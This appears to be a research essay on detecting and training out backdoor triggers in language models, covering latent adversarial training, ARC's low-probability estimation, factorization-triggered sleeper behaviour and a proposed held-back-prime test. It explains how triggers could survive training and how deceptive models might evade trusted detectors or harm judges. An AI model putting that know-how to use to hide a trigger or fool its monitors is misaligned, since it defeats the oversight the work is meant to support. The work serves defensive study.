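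Hubinger's weighting would give these triggers almost no weight, because their condition has almost no chance of holding in deployment. Activation attacks don't use this weighting, so when the adversary turns on the trigger inside the model and the model misbehaves, training penalizes the misbehavior.

In these cases the penalty does little damage because no useful task calls for the harmful behavior. Developers can therefore train it away without working out whether anyone could ever satisfy the condition. A model that is not disposed to misbehave can easily behave well even when its activations indicate that something impossible has happened.

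Requiring a model to survive activation attacks has greater drawbacks when a good model must represent bad behavior to do its job. A model that defends a computer network may need to predict what an attacker will do next. An activation adversary could copy the predicted attack into the part of the activations where the model stores its own next action. Training could then teach later layers to ignore the copy, or it could weaken the prediction, which would make the model worse at defense.

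The side effects measured so far range from slight in the contest models to severe in one model trained with BEEAR. Neither experiment tested whether the models could still predict an opponent.

It would help to distinguish perturbations that change what a model believes from those that change what it has decided to do. A good model can behave well while believing that the factors have appeared, but not if the adversary has written the decision to attack into its activations. This distinction resembles Hubinger's rule against descriptions that already contain the bad behavior, but applying it would take good interpretability tools, because directions in activation space aren't labeled as beliefs or decisions.

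### Estimating the probability of harm

ARC asks a different question: how likely is the model to cause a catastrophe? For a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a detector C that outputs 1 for catastrophic actions, ARC wants to estimate

P( C(M(x)) = 1 ) for x drawn from D,

even when the probability is so small that billions of samples would contain no catastrophe. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate. ARC expects such methods to be a form of relaxed adversarial training.

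The detector might be a weaker, trusted model with more time to examine each action. A stronger model could then choose harmful actions that the detector can't recognize, and some harmless actions might trigger false alarms. If harmless models set off false alarms more often than deceptive models make mistakes, we can't use the estimate to tell the two kinds of model apart.

To estimate the probability, ARC describes the distribution of activations at each layer and works out how the next layer changes it. The simplest version uses Gaussian distributions:

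1. Describe the inputs by their means and covariances.
2. Calculate the means and covariances that the next layer would produce, and use the Gaussian distribution that has them.
3. Repeat up to the detector's output, and read off the probability of a catastrophe.

An example with invented numbers shows why this can go wrong. Suppose two inputs are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A layer replaces negative values with 0, and the network causes harm if the two results add up to more than 6. Their sum has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.83. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation exceeds 6 with probability 1.5 × 10^−10, but the true probability is about 1.1 × 10^−5, some 70,000 times higher.

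ARC's Jacob Hilton describes the same problem in real models in *Low probability estimation* (2025). Hilton reports that when ARC modelled the scores for possible next tokens as Gaussian, the fit was poor in the tails.

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes latent adversarial training as roughly equivalent to sampling from a model of activations that adds Gaussian noise to those of real inputs. The adversary looks for the most harmful activations that are not too improbable under that model, so a better model of the activations could replace the simple limit on the perturbation's length.

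### The 3-SAT example

ARC illustrates its hopes with a model that acts catastrophically when its input satisfies a logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and each clause is an OR of three variables or their negations. Deciding whether any input satisfies such a formula is the 3-SAT problem, which most computer scientists believe is infeasible to solve in the worst case.

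It is still possible to make a sensible estimate of how often a random input satisfies the formula. A clause with three different variables fails for only one of their eight combinations, so it holds with probability 7/8. If the clauses were independent, a formula with m clauses would hold with probability

(7/8)^m.

One of ARC's formulas has three clauses and five variables. Treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)^3, or 0.67, for the fraction of inputs that satisfy the formula, while the correct value is 20/32, or 0.625. Accounting for the formula's structure improves the estimate. For example, if most variables appear without negation, inputs with many true variables satisfy many clauses at once, so the independence assumption gives too low a figure.

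The same reasoning works for a factorization trigger. If the toy network received two random 1,024-bit strings, the chance that they were the factors of RSA-2048 in either order would be 2/2^2048. Calculating this requires knowing that the number has two prime factors of that length, but not what they are. (ARC does not give this example.)

That figure is of little use for judging deployment, where someone may publish the factors. The model's behavior on inputs that contain them is what matters there. Hilton suggests that testers might specify a distribution implicitly, such as "inputs that hash to a long string of zeros", without being able to sample from it. In a footnote to *Competing with sampling*, ARC asks for the same flexibility so that developers could train out a response to the factors of RSA-2048 without factoring it. This is Christiano's pseudo-input idea with an algorithm in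 place of the overseer.

Estimating such probabilities accurately is at least NP-hard, so ARC wants estimates that are just good enough to notice deliberate harm. If the formula were random, (7/8)^m would be a reasonable guess. If training had selected a formula that many inputs satisfy, that guess would be far too low, but the training process would contain information about how it selected the formula. ARC hopes to collect that information during training.

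### Why ARC calls the framework flawed

ARC presents layer-by-layer modelling because it is easy to explain, and considers it fundamentally flawed for two reasons.

The method doesn't track how the network computed each value. In Read's earlier example, the stored and recomputed answers always match, so the network always outputs 1. A layer-by-layer estimate treats the two answers as independent coin flips and gives a probability of 0.5 that the network outputs 1.

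The other flaw concerns states that no input produces. If the distribution includes them, a model that checks its own activations for consistency can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. If the distribution includes only states that inputs produce, the estimate can be above zero only if the distribution assigns some probability to an input that causes harm.

ARC's example is a function on N inputs that is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or 1 on a single input, where no one can feasibly tell which. A reasonable estimate of the probability that it outputs 1 on a random input is 1/(2N). An estimate based only on real inputs would generally have to be 0, because any other answer would require knowing that the rare input exists.

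Latent adversarial training faces the same choice. An adversary allowed to use impossible states raises false alarms and can be misled by a self-checking model, but one limited to possible states has to find the factors. ARC suggests working with summary statistics, such as means and covariances, that need not correspond to any actual distribution.

### Sampling is ahead for now

ARC compared its early methods with importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Each method estimated how often a chosen token would be the top prediction of a transformer with one, two or four layers. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method was limited to the compute of about 65,000 forward passes.

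Importance sampling outperformed ARC's best method based on activations, which split each final activation vector into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs to turn n samples into n² artificial ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this method assumes the parts are independent but only ensures that they are uncorrelated, which can bias the result.

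ARC continues to work on activations because importance sampling can estimate an event's probability only by finding inputs that cause it. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but we can still estimate the probability of that output as 2^−256 by treating the hash as random.

Activation steering can also make sampling more efficient. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, steer a model towards harmful answers and then correct for having done so. If p(y) is the original model's probability of giving an answer y, and q(y) is the steered model's probability, they average

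p(y) / q(y) for harmful answers, and 0 for the rest.

In the earlier toy model, bad behavior has a probability of about two in a billion on ordinary text. If steering raised the switch to 1, nearly every sample would be bad, but each would be weighted by about 2 × 10^−9. A few of these weighted samples would estimate the probability correctly, while ordinary sampling would take around 500 million runs to produce one bad sample.

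This correction removes a kind of false alarm, because a harmful answer that the original model would almost never give gets almost no weight. But it also removes the evidence of a trigger. The estimate for a prompt without the factors is correct for that prompt but gives no information about a prompt that contains them.

Angell and colleagues' results still show that a short test can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took its single most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Their method matched these results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

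Small changes in a request also greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer. For Phi-4, rewording one request raised it from 5 × 10^−12 to 1.5 × 10^−3. The method requires access to the weights and a reliable judge of harm. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a strong misaligned system could evade the judge.

### Competing with sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted the more specific goal of doing at least as well as random sampling by analysing a network's structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to see one catastrophe. Someone who understood the structure could estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply the results.

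ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than the network's own description, that makes this possible. With the explanation and enough time for N runs of the network, an estimator should achieve

average squared error ≤ (variance of the network's output) / N,

which is what N random samples would achieve. The explanation need not make sense to people, because an algorithm would read it. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not fully defined. Roughly, it may not assume that behavior it has not examined resembles behavior it has.

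The first substantial result concerns multilayer perceptrons, simple networks without attention, whose weights are still random. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track means, covariances and higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. They prove that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, their best method can match sampling's accuracy while running faster by a factor of the network's width.

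In the experiments in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which used networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation. It was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using as much computation as N samples would take, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

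A random network has not been trained, so it cannot have learned a trigger. In trained networks, particular high-order cumulants can matter much more, and the current method would miss them. The method also breaks down as networks get deeper, as ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges. The contest offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, starting with random networks of eight hidden layers.

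### Watching training, and choosing the inputs

ARC plans to build up the explanation of a trained network during training, partly in response to obfuscation. Analysing a finished network with obfuscated weights may be hopeless, but an observer who watched the weights change might have recorded each structure before it became unreadable.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's account of this plan, says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. It also says that work on detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons is mostly set aside for now.

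Critics have focused on the choice of inputs. ARC states its principle for inputs drawn uniformly at random, but someone who plants a trigger may know things about deployment that the testers don't. ARC can represent realistic inputs by adding a generator that turns random noise into text, though the generator may never produce the trigger. ARC also asks for accuracy only on average over random contexts, because accuracy in the worst context would be "too much to ask for".

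ARC would learn the distribution of inputs by sampling data, which is acceptable because nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimized to deceive. But samples collected before anyone factors RSA-2048 won't contain its factors.

ARC recognized this difficulty in 2024. If a deceptive model expects to see the solution to some cryptographic puzzle and the testers don't think of that puzzle, their estimate will miss the danger. ARC hopes to understand the future inputs as well as the model does. For a factorization trigger, the testers would need to learn from the model that the factors were its trigger, but would not need the factors themselves.

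Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but he sees less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

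### A test with a held-back answer

A tester can check whether a perturbation budget covers the solution to a puzzle they made themselves, which nobody can do for the factors of RSA-2048. The following design is a proposal that no one appears to have run.

The tester multiplies two random primes and keeps the primes secret. A small research model does something easy to notice but harmless, such as switching to French, only when a prompt contains the primes. A second team, which knows about this behavior but not the primes, trains the model against activation attacks. The tester then enters the primes to see whether the model still behaves this way.

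The product has to be too large for the second team to factor. Now that RSA-896 has been factored, a 2,048-bit number would be a sensible choice. The model also has to calculate the product, because if it had learned the trigger from examples containing the primes, it could have memorized their digits, and the test would repeat the earlier keyword experiments.

Three comparison models would make the result easier to interpret:

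- A copy that receives the same further training without any attacks would show whether the trigger fades anyway.
- A model with a memorized string as its trigger would show whether the attack works at all.
- A model without a trigger would show how much ordinary ability the training costs.

Because the tester has the primes, they can also compute the activations the trigger produces, which no one can do for RSA-2048. They can measure how far these activations lie from the nearest training state and compare the trigger's effect with the perturbations the second team found. If the trigger survives, these measurements would help show whether the budget was too small, the search failed or the attack used the wrong mechanism.

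The earlier arguments predict different results for different designs:

| Design of the model | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| The attacked layer holds the switch, within the budget | The trigger stops working |
| The attacked layer holds the switch, beyond the budget | The trigger may survive |
| The check comes later, but the adversary can write the result in advance | The trigger stops working |
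| The check comes later, and nothing but the factors can start the behavior | The trigger survives |
| Only the factors can unlock the content | The trigger survives |

One success would not be enough. If the trigger stopped working in all 20 of 20 independently built models, Hubinger's formula would still give a 1 in 22 chance, or about 4.5%, that it would work in the next one. Lowering that chance to 1% would take 98 successes in a row. Both figures apply only to models built in the same way, so they would not cover a model that had developed its own trigger.
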